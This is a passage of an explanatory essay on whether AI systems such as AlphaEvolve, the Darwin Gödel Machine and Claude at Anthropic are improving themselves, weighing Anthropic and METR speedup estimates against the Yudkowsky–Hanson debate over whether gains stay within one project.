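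Anthropic repeats a test with each new model that bears more directly on feedback. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. AlphaEvolve gained 1 percent on code that experts had already optimized, which gives some idea of how large the difference can be.

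In September, Anthropic published an index of AI involvement in its research, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share was less than 1 percent in February according to Mint, and 1 percent in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured. Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages, so this figure too is self-reported.

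None of these numbers measures progress. A laboratory could hand over most of its work to AI and still progress no faster than before if the remaining work limited its speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

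METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gives a higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. If AI accounts for four-fifths of it, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

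This doesn't flatly contradict the August statement. Anthropic compared its pace with a world without AI assistance, while METR compared it with an earlier period in which the staff already had some. METR's data also extend two months later, when newer internal models were in use. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later gains look larger. Allowing for such doubts, METR put the speedup between 1.3 and 3.

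Staff who used the newest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress had less than doubled. The two figures cover different periods, and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, but one would also expect a large gap if research depends on inputs other than staff effort.

A pace that has doubled once is compatible with both sides' views. In the invented economy of minds and tools, closing the loop made growth jump and then settle at a new steady rate. An explosion would require the speedup itself to keep growing, for example from 1.9 to 3 to 6. The Indian Express reports that METR found AI's contribution increasing and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. That is some support for further speedup, but one year of data isn't enough to tell a one-time jump from the start of continuing acceleration.

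### The same four cases with three boundaries

The table shows whether each system improved itself under three choices of boundary. The last column shows whether the gain helped with later improvements, which doesn't depend on the boundary.

| Case | Boundary at the model's weights | Boundary at the model and its software | Boundary at the laboratory | Did the gain help later improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
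| Darwin Gödel Machine | No, the weights were frozen | Yes | Only if its researchers use the agent | Yes, within the run |
| Hyperagents | No, the weights were frozen | Yes, including the procedure for making changes | Only if its researchers use the agent | Yes, mainly as a head start |
| AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | Only if the next Gemini counts as the same model | No, AlphaEvolve's own program stayed the same | Yes | Yes, by about 1 percent of training time |
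| Claude at Anthropic | Only if the next Claude counts as the same model | Partly, where Claude writes its own scaffolding | Yes | Probably, at up to about twice the earlier pace |

Every row contains at least two different verdicts. The verdicts on the first two cases and AlphaEvolve reverse depending on where the observer draws the line. An observer who draws it around an agent and its code will find self-improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine but not in AlphaEvolve. One who draws it around the laboratory may well conclude the opposite, because AlphaEvolve lets Google train its next models slightly faster, while the other two projects mainly produced test scores.

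The experimental results are the same wherever we draw the line between the optimizer and its tools, and a frozen model remains frozen. Freezing the agent that makes the changes causes the gains to taper off, and an evolved meta agent adds 0.62 to the grading score where the original adds nothing. The Darwin Gödel Machine alters much more of itself than AlphaEvolve does, but it has improved only a test score, while AlphaEvolve's mundane change to one routine shortens the training of a leading model. Deeper changes do not always have larger practical effects, just as depth and coupling did not always go together in Yudkowsky's own examples.

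No published system yet redesigns the training of its own model and then runs on the result. Zhang and colleagues mention letting their agent rewrite its own training script as a future step, but leave it out because training a model takes so much computing power. Anthropic comes closest, but its staff and Claude share the redesign work, and the improved system is a new Claude that the company trains every few months.

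### Do the gains stay in one project?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over whether an improving AI's gains would spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky doubted that different AIs would trade "cognitive content", meaning concepts and skills in the form a system has learned them. He pointed out that nobody writing a chess program or a data-mining system could buy such content off the shelf. A programmer could get a database of old chess games, but the program still had to do all the learning itself. He argued that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and would in effect think in different languages. AIs with the same design and the same programmers might, with some effort, exchange what they had learned. But the designs that researchers presented at conferences differed so much that he couldn't imagine any two of them doing it. If skills can't move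 between projects, whichever project starts to improve fastest can get ahead of the rest and keep widening its lead.

Hanson replied that most technologies begin in many incompatible styles and then converge on a few standards, because groups that can share improvements beat loners who start from scratch. Researchers with their own visions ignore compatibility, but businesses can't. He also thought AI would need a vast stock of content that no one could assemble alone, and he saw Lenat's Cyc as one possible place to begin sharing it.

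Hanson was right about convergence. Nearly all leading language models now use versions of a single design, the transformer. Companies and universities publish *pretrained models*, whose weights contain what the models learned from enormous amounts of text, and anyone with suitable computers can download one and train it further. These models are very nearly the off-the-shelf content that Yudkowsky found missing. Developers also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's output. Qwen and Llama could learn from R1 without sharing its internal language because the output was text.

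Yudkowsky could say, correctly but narrowly, that distillation isn't trade in his sense, because the second model still has to learn from examples. But the explosion argument requires that gains not spread to rivals, which depends on how easily a rival can acquire the skill. Hanson's account has a weakness too. He dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, yet language models owe far more to raw text than to anything like Cyc. The content did turn out to be vast, but a single company could collect most of it from the internet.

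Gains in scaffolding transfer even more easily. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed around Anthropic's model also raised the SWE-bench score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23 to 33 percent. Zhang and colleagues published the code, so every other company can use an improvement found in a run with one company's model.

No AI project appears to be leaving the others behind, judging by how people rate their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that in March 2026 the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model with a 25-point lead would win about 54 percent of votes. The best model with private weights was 3.3 percent ahead of the best one whose weights anyone could download. If that percentage refers to the ratings, the lead was about 50 points,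 and the leading model would win about 57 percent of votes.

The gap between private and downloadable models is not closing, though. It was 0.5 percent in August 2024. Voters who compare answers to ordinary questions may also not notice how much better one model is at research, the ability that would drive an explosion. And a leaderboard only ranks models that people outside the company can use.

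That last limitation matters more than it used to. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, and that the company trained three of them between July and October. Other developers cannot distill these models without seeing their outputs. According to Diario Popular, Anthropic also removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, saying it could help other developers. When a laboratory uses its best model only in-house and edits what outsiders publish about it, its methods have fewer ways to spread.

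Some gains are also of little use to anyone else. AlphaEvolve tuned a routine in Gemini's architecture and a circuit for chips that Google designs. A rival could learn the method but would have to find its own improvements. Even a rival who learned everything would still need the computing power to use it.

Acceleration also means that a fixed delay leaves followers further behind. Suppose, hypothetically, that competitors reproduce whatever a leading company does six months later. At the old pace, they are six months of progress behind. If the leader moves at 1.9 times the old pace, the same delay puts them behind by more than eleven months of progress at the old pace. If the pace kept rising, the gap in capability would keep growing even though the delay stayed the same. This would be far from FOOM, because the followers would be accelerating too, on the same curve six months later. But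 the speedup could still produce locality, even in an industry that shares as much as Hanson expected.

So far, the evidence favors Hanson on the question he and Yudkowsky argued about, whether skills can pass between different AIs. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more likely to be right than his reason for it, because companies can withhold skills that their AIs could easily share.

### What people still supply

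People still decide what is worth doing. In a typical use of AlphaEvolve, described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to write the instructions, provide a first version of the code and build the evaluator that scores each attempt. This setup can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out what to reward before the system produced valid solutions.

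Anthropic had its agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week recovered roughly 23 percent of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

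Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude could take over some of the decisions about what to do next in research. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 percent. The selection favors Claude, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20 percent of the time. The trend is therefore more informative than the win rates themselves, and it depends on Claude judging Claude's suggestions fairly.

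The company argues that this may not matter much. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, it says, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI handles that and people set the direction, each researcher can steer far more work than before. This seems to explain why progress has sped up. It also implies that the speedup is limited as long as people do the steering, since nobody can direct an unlimited number of projects.

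People also judge the results, and at Anthropic human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than engineers can check it. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. After running this reviewer on old code, the company estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August, so even a low rate of missed errors could add up.

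Progress also depends on computing power, which neither researchers nor agents can produce by thinking. Anthropic expects that if Claude ever designed its own successor, the pace of progress would depend entirely on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found more efficient ways to use it. For now, how to divide that supply is another choice about priorities. The Business Times reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. In the research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 percent.
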